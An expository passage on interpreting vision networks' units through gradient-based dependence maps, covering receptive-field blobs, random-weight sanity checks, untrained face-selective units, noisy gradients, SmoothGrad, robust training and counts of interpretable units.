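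Averaging blurs even a single kind of object if its pose or position varies, so a blurred average doesn't prove that a unit responds to unrelated things. Rafegas and colleagues also counted the categories among each unit's top 100 images. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units had fewer than 40 of the network's 1,000 categories. But those categories include many dog breeds, so a unit that responded equally to all the breeds would seem unselective by this count, even if its average showed a clear dog's face.

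Some networks store a single image or video. Given a position in the image, or a frame number for a video, they output colour. A map for such a network shows how much a unit contributes to each pixel of the output. In *Explaining the Implicit Neural Canvas*, Padmanabhan, Gwilliam and colleagues (2024) found that, in a network storing one image, maps from the early layers showed wave patterns and maps from the last layer looked more like the image. Units in a video network tended to follow edges, colours and textures. Nearly half of the units in one layer of the image network contributed almost nothing to any pixel, so their maps had hardly any pattern to interpret.

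The wave patterns might not be learned. The image network received each position as a list of wave values, so waves could appear in the early layers whatever the weights were. Settling the question would require mapping the same network before training.

### The blob that comes from the wiring

In a convolutional network, we can calculate part of the map without training the network. Suppose the image is a single row of pixels, every unit takes input from three neighbouring positions in the layer below, all weights are 1, and there is no nonlinearity. A first-layer unit depends equally on three pixels, so its map is (1, 1, 1). A second-layer unit takes input from three first-layer units whose fields overlap, so its map is (1, 2, 3, 2, 1). In the third layer, the map is (1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1).

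Each number is the number of paths from that pixel to the unit. After 20 layers, 41 pixels can affect the unit, but the outermost pixels have only one path each, while the central pixel has about 377 million.

The spread follows the same mathematics as diffusion. Going back through one layer, a path moves one pixel to the left, stays where it is, or moves one pixel to the right. If we pick a path at random, these steps are equally likely, so the variance of one step is:

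[(−1)² + 0² + 1²] / 3 = 2/3

The steps are independent, so their variances add up to 2n/3 after n layers. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of their sum approaches a bell curve, or Gaussian, as n grows. After 20 layers its standard deviation is √(20 × 2/3), or about 3.7 pixels. Roughly 95 percent of the dependence lies within two standard deviations of the centre, which covers about 15 of the 41 pixels. In a two-dimensional image, the dependence spreads this way both vertically and horizontally, which produces a round blob.

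Luo, Li and colleagues give the general result in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. For n layers with kernels k pixels wide, where a kernel is the grid of weights that slides across the image:

σ = √[n(k² − 1) / 12]

The effective receptive field is the region in which pixels have a non-negligible effect on the unit, while the theoretical receptive field includes every pixel with any path to the unit. The theoretical field's width grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the effective field's width grows only with the square root of that number. Quadrupling the layers therefore makes the theoretical field about four times as wide and the effective field only twice as wide.

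With random weights, positive and negative paths tend to cancel, so the expected gradient at every pixel is zero, but its variance spreads by the same rule as before. The map of a single random unit therefore looks like static that is strongest in the middle. Averaging the squared gradients of many such units reveals the smooth blob. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, the blob was still nearly Gaussian when they added ReLUs. The derivation makes simplifying assumptions, including that the gradients do not depend on the weights, which is false for networks with nonlinearities.

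We should thus expect an untrained unit's map to be strong in the centre and weak at the edges. If a dog is in the middle of the picture, such a map will fall mostly on the dog.

### What training and newer designs change

Training can make the blob wider. Luo and colleagues trained a network to label every part of a street scene. Its top units had a theoretical field 505 pixels wide, but their effective field grew from about 100 pixels wide at the start of training to almost 150 by the end. The effective field also grew in a network they trained to classify small photographs.

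Training can make maps smoother too. In *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) compared the kernels of networks before and after training. In an 11-layer network trained on small photographs, neighbouring weights became more alike in layers 2 to 6, so those layers came closer to averaging over neighbouring positions. With training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this happened in every layer examined except the first. Such averaging makes a network less sensitive to small shifts and distortions of the image.

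Smoothness is therefore ambiguous evidence. The 20-layer calculation assumed kernels with equal weights, so training that evens out the weights can turn the static of a random network into something closer to the smooth blob. If a unit's map is smoother than those of its untrained controls, training may well have changed how the unit combines neighbouring pixels, but the unit doesn't necessarily detect any particular object.

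The square-root rule does not hold for all modern networks. In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) measured trained ResNets, which are convolutional networks with "skip connections" that let signals bypass some layers. They fitted a Gaussian to the positive gradients, averaged over many photographs of birds. ResNet-50 has a theoretical field of 427 pixels, and its Gaussian had a standard deviation of about 64. ResNet-152 has three times as many layers and a theoretical field of 1,451 pixels, but its Gaussian was slightly narrower, at about 60. This fits with an analysis by Luo and colleagues, in which skip connections made the effective field smaller. Kim and colleagues averaged over all the channels at the central position, so their measurements describe the layer as a whole, and a single unit could have a different map.

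Kim and colleagues also found a fine checkerboard inside the blob, with strong and weak pixels next to each other. Although this regular, striking pattern appeared in a trained network, it didn't show what any unit detected. It came from kernels of odd width that move two pixels at a time. Suppose a kernel three pixels wide covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 contribute twice, and pixels 2, 4 and 6 contribute once. Over several layers, this overlap makes some pixels much more influential than their neighbours. When the researchers enlarged the kernels to even widths and continued training, the checkerboard disappeared.

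The calculation also doesn't apply to vision transformers, so their maps need separate controls. These newer networks divide the image into patches and can combine information from distant patches within a single layer.

### Maps from networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned the untrained control into a general test of mapping methods. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time, from the output layer back to the first. After each step, they made a new map of the same photograph and compared it with the map from the trained network. If a method makes the same map from random weights, the map can't be evidence of anything the network has learned.

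Adebayo and colleagues mapped class scores, but the test also works for hidden units. A hidden unit's map depends only on its own weights and those in the layers below it, so these are the weights to randomize. Randomizing the layers above would leave the map unchanged and make even a good method appear to fail.

When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights, gradient maps changed, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, a method that marks coarse regions using a late convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that produces much cleaner pictures, stayed nearly the same. They also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sudden changes in brightness and needs no training.

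Two other methods had mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by each pixel's brightness. The other, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank baseline and the photograph, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. In the maps for a picture of a bird, the bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized many layers. They measured the similarity between maps by ranking the pixels in each by value and correlating the rankings. When they ignored the signs of the values, the maps stayed similar, but when they kept the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers. The multiplication preserved the bird's outline, but randomization had changed which pixels would raise the score if brightened and which would lower it.

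A second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. Such networks can memorize their training images, and these reached more than 95 percent accuracy on them, but they do no better than guessing on new images. Gradient maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit, and integrated gradients still showed the digit so clearly that someone judging by eye could have mistaken the maps for those of a network trained on the correct labels.

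#### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Like the ordinary gradient, guided backpropagation blocks paths through ReLUs whose output is zero, but it also blocks every negative value arriving from the layers above. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a random network with one convolutional layer and enough kernels, this extra rule makes the map approximately recover the input image, whichever class score is used. The ordinary gradient gives random noise in the same network.

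For example, suppose many units receive a patch of two pixels with brightnesses (1, 0), and their weights w₁ and w₂ are random, each as likely to be positive as negative. A unit is active only if w₁ is positive. Among the active units, w₁ has a positive average and w₂ averages out to zero, so their average weights have the same pattern as the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up the weights of active units, multiplied only by positive numbers, so the sum has this pattern too. The ordinary gradient uses positive and negative multipliers equally often, so the pattern cancels.

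Nie and colleagues estimate that a realistic number of units, about a thousand, is enough to keep the error of this average below 0.1 for colour kernels of 3 by 3 pixels. They also tested a trained network on a photograph of a tabby cat. The guided maps looked almost the same whether they were computed for the highest class score or for the scores of randomly chosen classes, but the gradient map changed greatly.

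Their analysis also covers the method that Zeiler and Fergus used to trace one channel's activation to grass in the background. In networks with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small region, this method behaves much like guided backpropagation. The grass interpretation may still be right, since the method marked the grass and not the objects in front of it. But the evidence would be stronger if maps of other channels, made from the same photographs, did not mark the grass.

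#### What failing or passing the test means

Guided backpropagation passes some tests of this kind. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and compared networks trained to recognize one or the other. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation marked the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. So whether a method passes can depend on the images and the task. In a photograph of a single object on a plain background, a map that copies the photograph will look much like a map that correctly marks the object.

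How the weights are randomized also matters. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradient calculation unmodified were sensitive to randomized weights. But it also suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map from the trained network could then differ from its control only because the control is noisier.

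Researchers still use the test for newer networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a vision transformer designed to show how much each patch contributes to the result. Randomizing the weights changed the maps considerably, and the paper concludes that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights. Such maps could still mark the wrong regions.

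### Units that prefer faces before training

Random networks can also contain units that seem selective. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Baek, Song and colleagues gave AlexNet random weights and showed it faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They counted each position in a channel as a separate unit, giving 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer. On average, about 250 of these, or 0.58 percent, responded significantly more to faces than to the other images.

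Chance alone could not easily explain so many units. Baek and colleagues required a P value below 0.001, without correcting for the number of units. If no unit had any real preference, about 22 would still pass a single two-sided test at that level in favour of faces. The selected units also responded more to faces in four sets of images that the researchers had not used to choose them, and less to scrambled faces than to intact ones.

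Some of these units had maps with a face-like arrangement. Baek and colleagues used reverse correlation with 2,500 images of bright and dark spots, but they mixed each result into the next set of images and repeated this 100 times. On average, the resulting maps correlated more with photographs of faces than the maps of units that preferred other objects did.

The selection of units probably explains part of this resemblance. Random weights make each unit respond most to a different pattern, and some of these patterns will happen to match the typical arrangement of a face. By choosing the units that responded most to faces, the researchers also chose units whose maps were likely to look like faces. They made a second set of pictures with an image generator, but these are weaker evidence of what the untrained network contains, because the generator had already learned from real photographs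 what natural images look like.

Baek and colleagues tested untrained networks on 1,000 categories of photographs and found selective units for 39 of them, so this selectivity was not unique to faces. The networks tended to have more selective units for objects with a simple, distinctive arrangement.

The effect of training on the face units depended on the images. After training on ImageNet with extra face images, there were fewer face-selective units than in the untrained network, but they were more selective, and their maps clearly showed a face. After training on categories without recognizable faces, their selectivity fell and the face-like arrangement in the maps broke down. Counting selective units can therefore be misleading, because the count can fall even when selectivity rises.

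Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, dispute that untrained networks have category-selective units in any strong sense. They tested 20 untrained networks, made from four architectures with five sets of random weights each. A unit counted as face-selective only if its response to faces exceeded its response to every other category with a t value above 7 (P of about 7 × 10⁻¹²). None of the untrained networks met this criterion across faces, bodies and scenes, whereas selective units appeared reliably in trained networks. With a threshold of 3, they found some units in untrained networks, but these units' preferences did not consistently carry over to new images.

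Much of the disagreement is about how strong a preference has to be. Baek and colleagues used a far more lenient threshold and different comparison categories. The preferences they found did hold for new faces, so the two studies still conflict on whether weak preferences in untrained networks are reliable. But both are compatible with the view that random wiring can produce weak preferences and that strong ones require training. Anyone claiming that training created a face unit therefore needs to report how selective the unit is and how selective the best units in an untrained network are.

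### What a map must show beyond its control

We can conclude that a pattern was learned only if the trained network's map differs from random networks' maps in the respect that the claim is about, and by more than the random networks' maps differ from each other. Some difference is expected even without training, because the maps of two random networks also differ.

Suppose a researcher claims that a unit has learned to depend on a terrier's face. The researcher could measure the share of the total absolute gradient that falls on the face, both for the trained unit and for units in the same layer of several networks with random weights, using the same photograph and method. If the face is near the centre of the unit's receptive field, the blob alone might put 40 percent of the gradient there, so 42 percent for the trained unit would be unremarkable. If the trained unit had 75 percent and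 hardly any of the untrained units exceeded 50 percent, training would be the likely explanation.

The control also has to repeat any selection the researcher made. A researcher who picked the most dog-like map from 10,000 trained units should compare it with the most dog-like map from 10,000 units with random weights, not with a typical one. A search can find selective units even without training, as the face units of Baek and colleagues show.

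A comparison with random weights can show that training mattered, but not which part of the training produced the pattern. To find that out, one can change the training and keep the architecture the same. Examples include networks trained on shuffled labels and the networks that Baek and colleagues trained with and without faces. Burger and colleagues varied the kind of noise that their networks learned to remove. When the noise was horizontal stripes, the first-layer weights often developed horizontal stripes too, whereas with isolated black and white pixels, many of the weights formed long edges. Each first-layer unit was connected to every pixel of the patch, so the wiring didn't favour horizontal patterns, and the stripes must have come from the training data.

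## Why do many maps look like noise?

A dependence map can look like static because the unit responds to several unrelated things, but a unit that responds reliably to one definite thing can have such a map too. Backpropagation computes the gradient exactly, so the specks aren't measurement error, and repeating the calculation on the same image gives the same specks in the same places.

### Pixels that cancel a distraction

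The simplest cause already appears in a linear unit with two pixels, an example from Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*. The unit has to recover a signal, y. The first pixel contains the signal plus a distractor, d, which might be the lighting. The second pixel contains only the distractor:

x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

The unit computes x₁ − x₂ to recover y, so its weights are (1, −1). Its gradient map marks both pixels equally strongly, although the second contains no signal. The map is correct about sensitivity, because brightening the second pixel alone would lower the activation. But the unit uses that pixel only to subtract the lighting.

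The distractor can even dominate the map. If the second pixel contains only a tenth of the distractor, so that x₂ = 0.1d, the unit has to multiply that pixel by −10 to cancel it. The pixel without the signal then has a gradient ten times as large as the pixel with the signal. A dog unit's weights have to cancel the effects of lighting, shadows, backgrounds and much else, spread over thousands of pixels, and such weights need not look like a dog.

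To find the signal, Kindermans and colleagues measure how each pixel varies with the activation over real images:

pattern value of pixel j = covariance of xⱼ and a / variance of a

If signal and distractor are unrelated, this gives (1, 0), which places the signal in the first pixel. Reverse correlation uses nearly the same formula but gives (1, −1), because in random noise the two pixels vary independently and there is no shared distractor to cancel. However, the pattern does not measure how much the unit depends on each pixel. If grass usually surrounds dogs, grass pixels will get high values even if the unit does not respond to them.

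Kindermans and colleagues tested the idea on VGG-16, a 16-layer network for photographs. For each unit, they estimated which part of its input from the layer below carried the signal, removed that part, and checked how well a linear formula could still predict the unit's output from the rest. In the first layer, estimates based on the unit's weights removed some of the information. In higher layers, they did little better than random directions, while patterns learned from data removed much more. This test favours the patterns because the researchers derived them by optimizing the same measure. In another test, they replaced patches of the image in order of estimated importance and measured the fall in class probability. The simple covariance pattern did worse than the weights in this test, and only a version with separate patterns for active and inactive units did clearly better than the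 weights.

### Gradients that change with the image

The gradient in a ReLU network changes with the image, because each image leaves different paths active. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how quickly this makes the gradients at different inputs unrelated as networks get deeper. Their networks had random weights, one number as input, one as output, and 200 units in each hidden layer. They plotted the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next, and they call such gradients "shattered".

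The rate follows from counting paths. Suppose a network has L layers of N units, each input activates half the units in every layer, and any two inputs have a quarter of the units in common, as if coin flips had decided. Each input then has (N/2)^L active paths, and two inputs share (N/4)^L of them. Each path contributes the product of its weights, and with random weights these products are uncorrelated, so only the shared paths make the two gradients alike:

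correlation = (N/4)^L / (N/2)^L = 1/2^L

After ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001. Skip connections slow the decline because they provide paths that don't depend on which units are active. Batch normalization, which rescales activations to a standard range, slows it much further in networks with skip connections. In the table, β scales each layer's contribution before the network adds it to the signal that bypassed the layer.

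| Network with random weights | Correlation between gradients at two inputs | Value for 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2^L | practically 0 |
| Skip connections | (3/4)^L | practically 0 |
| Skip connections and batch normalization, β = 1 | roughly 1/(β√L) | 0.1 |
| Skip connections and batch normalization, β = 0.1 | roughly 1/(β√L) | 0.7 |

Balduzzi and colleagues saw the same contrast in convolutional networks that took small photographs as input. At 50 layers, the gradients of plain networks no longer had the structure visible at two layers, but the gradients of networks with skip connections still did.

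These results are limited as an explanation of dependence maps. The formula compares gradients at two quite different inputs, and nearly identical images have more active units in common than such inputs do. It also doesn't compare neighbouring pixels within one map. It holds at initialization, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training.

Direct evidence shows that trained networks have unstable gradients too. *SmoothGrad* tracked the derivatives for one pixel of a photograph while adding noise too faint for people to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest derivative in the map. So a gradient map can depend on differences between images that people can't see.

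Max-pooling also adds noise. A max-pooling layer passes the gradient back only to the position with the largest activation in each region, and the other positions get zero. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that the share of fine detail in a ResNet50's gradients jumped at each max-pooling step. Networks with average-pooling clearly departed from this trend. An untrained ResNet50 behaved much like the trained one, so this part of the noise comes from the architecture, as do the checkerboard patterns from strided kernels.

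### Features that move

Averaging maps over images blurs a feature whose position varies, and if the maps keep their signs, the feature can almost vanish. Suppose a unit responds to a bright pixel immediately to the left of a dark one, anywhere in a row of 11 pixels. On any one image, its gradient is 1 at the bright pixel, −1 at the dark pixel and 0 elsewhere. Suppose we average the maps from ten images, one for each possible position of the edge. The average is 0.1 at the first pixel, −0.1 at the last and 0 at the nine in between, because each of those nine is the bright side of the edge once and the dark side once. Averaging absolute values instead gives 0.2 at all nine, a flat band that doesn't look like an edge either.

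Changes in an object's position from image to image can also affect the map of a single image. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) made images from two blocks, one above the other. One block contained a handwritten digit, which determined the correct class, and the other contained a meaningless square pattern. The digit was at the top in some images and at the bottom in others. The gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks, even though only the digit mattered. Shah and colleagues attribute the highlighting of the meaningless block to other images in the dataset, which have a digit in that position. They also proved that the effect occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the task.

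A map with this "feature leakage" may still show the network's sensitivity correctly. A network that detects digits in both places may well respond if someone starts to draw a digit in the meaningless block. Likewise, a dog unit could be sensitive to the empty lawn next to the dog because dogs appeared in that part of other photographs.

### Accidents of training

Before training, a network's weights are random, and the training images usually arrive in random order. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much these accidents affect gradients. They trained 30 networks of the same design on ten categories of photographs, starting from different random weights. All 30 reached similar accuracies, between 87.4 and 89.1 percent. For each photograph, the researchers computed the average gradient map of the class score and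 the standard deviation at each pixel, and combined them into a signal-to-noise ratio:

ratio = √(Σⱼ meanⱼ²) / √(Σⱼ standard deviationⱼ²)

The average ratio was 0.59. Across three designs and two sets of photographs, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.59, so the variation between networks was about twice as large as what they had in common. At a ratio of 0.59, about a quarter of the squared gradient in a typical map is common to all the networks (0.59² / (1 + 0.59²) ≈ 0.26).

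The starting weights were only one cause. In a separate comparison, giving all networks the same starting weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, and the maps still showed the important features in different places. In experiments with small networks, wider layers raised the ratio, extra layers lowered it, and adding nonlinearities lowered it most.

Woerl and colleagues found that averaging the maps of many networks reduces this variation. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of networks, so 30 networks improve it about 5.5 times and 50 networks about 7 times. Averaging works for class scores because every network has a score for "golf ball". It doesn't work directly for hidden units, since the 37th unit of a layer in one network has no particular connection to the 37th unit in another.

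Each map correctly gives the gradient of its own network, and equally accurate networks can depend on different pixels, so the variation between maps isn't noise for any one network. It is a nuisance when studying what distinguishes golf balls from other objects, but averaging it away would remove some of the information about what a unit in a particular network depends on.

### Is the static part of what the network does?

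Researchers disagree about whether a noisy map describes the network well. *SmoothGrad* (2017) left open whether the scattered pixels were central to the network's decisions, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still called it uncertain whether the noise reflects learned features or a limitation of the method.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the noise reflects the network's reliance on sharp changes in its input. They trained networks that differed only in how smoothly the activation function bends at zero, and measured the average fineness of detail in their gradient maps. The maps scored 0.390 for a ReLU network and 0.202 for a network with a smooth version of the ReLU, so the network's own function affected the noise. This experiment is better evidence than their theoretical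 argument, which relies on simplifying assumptions. It also suggests that the problem is partly due to older designs, since *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that smooth activation functions are now the norm.

Muzellec and colleagues, however, treat much of the fine detail as an artifact. They used gradients to predict how a network's output would change when the image changed slightly. Removing the fine detail from the gradient made these predictions only a little worse, while shuffling the gradient or setting it to zero made them much worse.

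Both findings can be true, because the static can have little effect when an image changes in ordinary ways and a large effect when the change follows the static exactly. Suppose 10,000 pixels have gradients of 0.01 or −0.01 in no visible order. If every pixel changes by 0.01, up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the activation typically changes by about √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in the direction of its gradient, the effects add up to 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, a hundred times as much. Changes of this second kind are the basis of adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that make a network give a wrong answer.

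### Averaging over noisy copies

The best-known remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times, computes a gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results. If g(x) is the gradient map at image x, the smoothed map is:

(1/n) Σᵢ g(x + noiseᵢ)

*SmoothGrad* recommends adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the image's brightness range. Averaging over more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference to the maps. The researchers judged by eye that, in a random sample of 200 images, the smoothed maps were consistently more coherent than plain gradients and had more of the marked pixels on the object.

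The average of the gradients is also the gradient of the unit's average activation over noisy copies of the input. A smoothed map is therefore an exact gradient map of a different function, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. Adding less noise to the input brings this function closer to the original unit, but the static returns to the map.

For example, a unit with one input pixel x and the activation max(0, x − 1) has a gradient of 0 at x = 0.9. The smoothed gradient averages over noisy copies of the input, each with a gradient of 1 if the noise pushes x above 1 and 0 otherwise, so it equals the probability that the noise exceeds 0.1. This probability is 2 percent for noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, 31 percent for 0.2 and 46 percent for 1. The smoothed gradient correctly shows that the unit would respond to a slightly brighter pixel, which the ordinary gradient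 does not show, but its value depends on the noise level the researcher chooses.

Changing the noise level can change which pixels look important, as *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves for a variant that averages squared gradients. Noise can also make pixels darker than black or brighter than white, and *AdaptGrad* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) connects these impossible values with extra noise in the smoothed map. Some of the remaining specks may come from using too few noisy copies. *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids sampling the copies and is more than a hundred times faster.

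The effect of smoothing on a map depends on the network. In the experiment by Mehrpanah and colleagues, SmoothGrad lowered the fineness score from 0.390 to 0.286 for the ReLU network, but only from 0.202 to 0.196 for the smooth network. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the score hardly changed (0.222 to 0.221). Smoothing also doesn't remove the effects of chance in training. Woerl and colleagues combined SmoothGrad with integrated gradients and still found signal-to-noise ratios between 0.47 and 0.88.

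In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) get clearer maps without noisy copies. They leave the network's activations unchanged, but when they trace a class score back to the pixels, each ReLU passes a fraction of the signal instead of all or nothing. The fraction approximates the probability that the unit would be active on similar images, much like the 31 percent in the one-pixel example. Across three networks, replacing gradients with this method improved scores for faithfulness, stability and location in 46 of 60 comparisons. The result is still not the unit's gradient, and because guided backpropagation failed, any altered backward rule needs a control with random weights.

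### Networks trained to resist small changes

Training the network differently can also produce clean gradients. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that the gradients of such networks match what people see in the image much better than those of ordinary networks. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect in networks made resistant to small changes by a different technique, randomized smoothing.

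A mathematical example from Tsipras and colleagues shows why we may learn little about the ordinary network from the clean map. Suppose there are two classes, one strong pixel that indicates the correct class 95 percent of the time, and 10,000 weak pixels. Each weak pixel has a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.04 for one class and −0.04 for the other. A single weak pixel is nearly useless, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses this average is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Its gradient map is equally faint at all 10,000 weak pixels and zero at the strong one.

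Shifting each weak pixel by 0.08 towards the wrong class makes this classifier wrong almost every time. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the strong pixel instead. Its map is clear, with a single bright dot on the one pixel that the first classifier did not use, but it is less accurate than the first classifier and is right only 95 percent of the time.

In real networks, Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images when there was plenty of training data. But the loss can be small, and *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that networks trained to resist only very slight changes had clear gradients and were about as accurate as ordinary networks. Even then, the clear map comes from a network with different weights, whose units need not correspond to those of the ordinary network.

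The robust network's map seems to be a better guide to the robust network itself. In the two-block experiment of Shah and colleagues, the maps of adversarially trained networks marked only the digit. The researchers also trained new networks on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, or only those with the smallest. The pixels with the largest gradients were consistently more useful when the gradients came from adversarially trained networks, but sometimes clearly were not when they came from ordinary networks.

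*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) proposes that a robust network reacts less to changes that make an image unrealistic than to changes between realistic images, so its gradient mostly consists of realistic changes. This fits the distractor example, in which a pixel had a weight of −10. Changing that pixel alone by 0.1 changes the activation by 1, and adversarial training discourages this kind of sensitivity.

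### What a noisy map leaves open

The classifier that averages 10,000 weak pixels is almost never wrong, but its map has no visible pattern. A unit with random weights can also have a patternless map, without detecting anything in particular. A noisy map therefore doesn't show whether a unit detects anything definite.

Measuring a unit's activations on new images tests its selectivity directly, so it can show whether a unit with a noisy map detects something. Covering larger patches of each photograph may then show which part the response comes from. Because units with noisy maps may still detect something, the share of clear maps in a random sample of units is a poor estimate of the share of units that detect something.

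## How many randomly chosen units can people make sense of?

We can estimate what share of a layer's units have a recognizable pattern by counting how many do in a random sample, but not in a hand-picked one. Suppose 8 of 20 random units show a pattern. The best estimate for the whole layer is 40 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 64 percent. If the true share were below 19 percent, fewer than 2.5 percent of such samples would contain 8 or more units with a pattern. If it were above 64 percent, fewer than 2.5 percent would contain 8 or fewer. If 80 of 200 random units showed a pattern, the estimate would still be 40 percent, but the interval would narrow to about 33 to 47 percent.

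The share of clear units in a sample also depends on how the units are drawn. Suppose a network has a layer of 100 units, 80 of them clear, and a layer of 900 units, 180 of them clear. Then 26 percent of all its units are clear. But if we first pick a layer at random and then a unit within it, half of the units we draw will be clear on average, because the small layer counts as much as the large one.

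Random sampling also does not determine what counts as making sense of a unit. Researchers have used several tests, some much easier to pass than others.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgement by eye with a calculation. They assembled a large set of images with labels for more than a thousand concepts, such as objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels specify which pixels show the concept. For each channel of a convolutional network, they recorded the activation at every position in every image and found the threshold that only 0.5 percent of these activations exceed. They enlarged each grid of activations to the size of the image and marked the pixels above the threshold. If the channel detects lamps, the marked pixels should mostly fall on lamps.

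The score for a unit and a concept is the intersection over union, added up over the whole set of images:

score = pixels both marked and labelled "lamp" / pixels marked, labelled "lamp" or both

For example, if a unit marks 10,000 pixels, 20,000 pixels show lamps and 2,000 pixels are in both groups, the score is 2,000 / 28,000, or about 0.07. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its score exceeds 0.04. Two regions of equal size reach that score when they share just 8 percent of their pixels, but chance would produce far less overlap. A unit that marked 0.5 percent of the pixels at random would score about 0.003 for a concept that covers 1 percent of them.

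A unit cannot reach the same cut-off for a very common concept. If grey covers 20 percent of all pixels, a unit that marks only grey can score at most 0.5 / 20, or 0.025. A unit also fails if it detects something that the images have no label for. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The method is therefore better at comparing networks than at estimating how many units a person could understand.

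Bau and colleagues asked people to judge units in a version of AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. Human annotators had already described these units in earlier work by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues. For each unit, online raters looked at 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted and said whether a given phrase described most of those regions. A unit counted as interpretable if the raters agreed with the earlier human description. A second group of raters then judged the human descriptions of the interpretable units again, and raters also judged the labels Network Dissection had assigned to those units.

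| Layer | Interpretable units | Share of the layer | Human descriptions that the second group accepted | Network Dissection labels that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 91% | 71% |

Of the 1,376 units, 882 (64 percent) were interpretable. These counts include every unit in the five layers, so they have no sampling error for this network, but other networks may differ. The counts also depend on the raters, since the second group rejected 9 to 24 percent of the descriptions the first had accepted.

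The automatic labels were less successful. Raters accepted them for about 138 of the 256 units in the last layer, but for only about 21 of the 96 in the first layer, where the available colour and texture labels often did not fit. Random mixtures of the last layer's units matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves, so the long list of concepts does not fully explain the matches.

### A test that almost every unit passes

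*Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (Na, Choe and colleagues, 2019) studied convolutional networks that classify or translate text and reported a much higher figure, with more than 90 percent of the units in every layer interpretable.

For each unit, the researchers took the ten training sentences with the highest activations and split them into phrases, words and parts of words. They repeated each piece to the length of an average training sentence, as in "law law law law", and kept the three that activated the unit most. A unit passed if a sentence made of one repeated piece activated it more strongly than its top real sentences did.

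A unit can pass this test without detecting anything meaningful. Suppose a unit gives every word a fixed score, and its activation for a sentence is the average of these scores. An average can't be higher than the highest score in it, so repeating the highest-scoring word will activate the unit more than any ordinary sentence, even if the scores are random. The units that Na and colleagues studied combine neighbouring characters in more complicated ways, but their activations are also averages over the sentence, so repetition probably gives them a similar advantage. Running the same test on a network with random weights would show how large this advantage is.

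The test also fails some units that people can make sense of. One failing unit had top sentences full of commas, which a person would soon notice, but the list of candidate pieces did not include punctuation. Another failing unit had no visible pattern. The 90 percent for text networks and the 64 percent for AlexNet therefore measure different things and don't show that text units are easier to understand.

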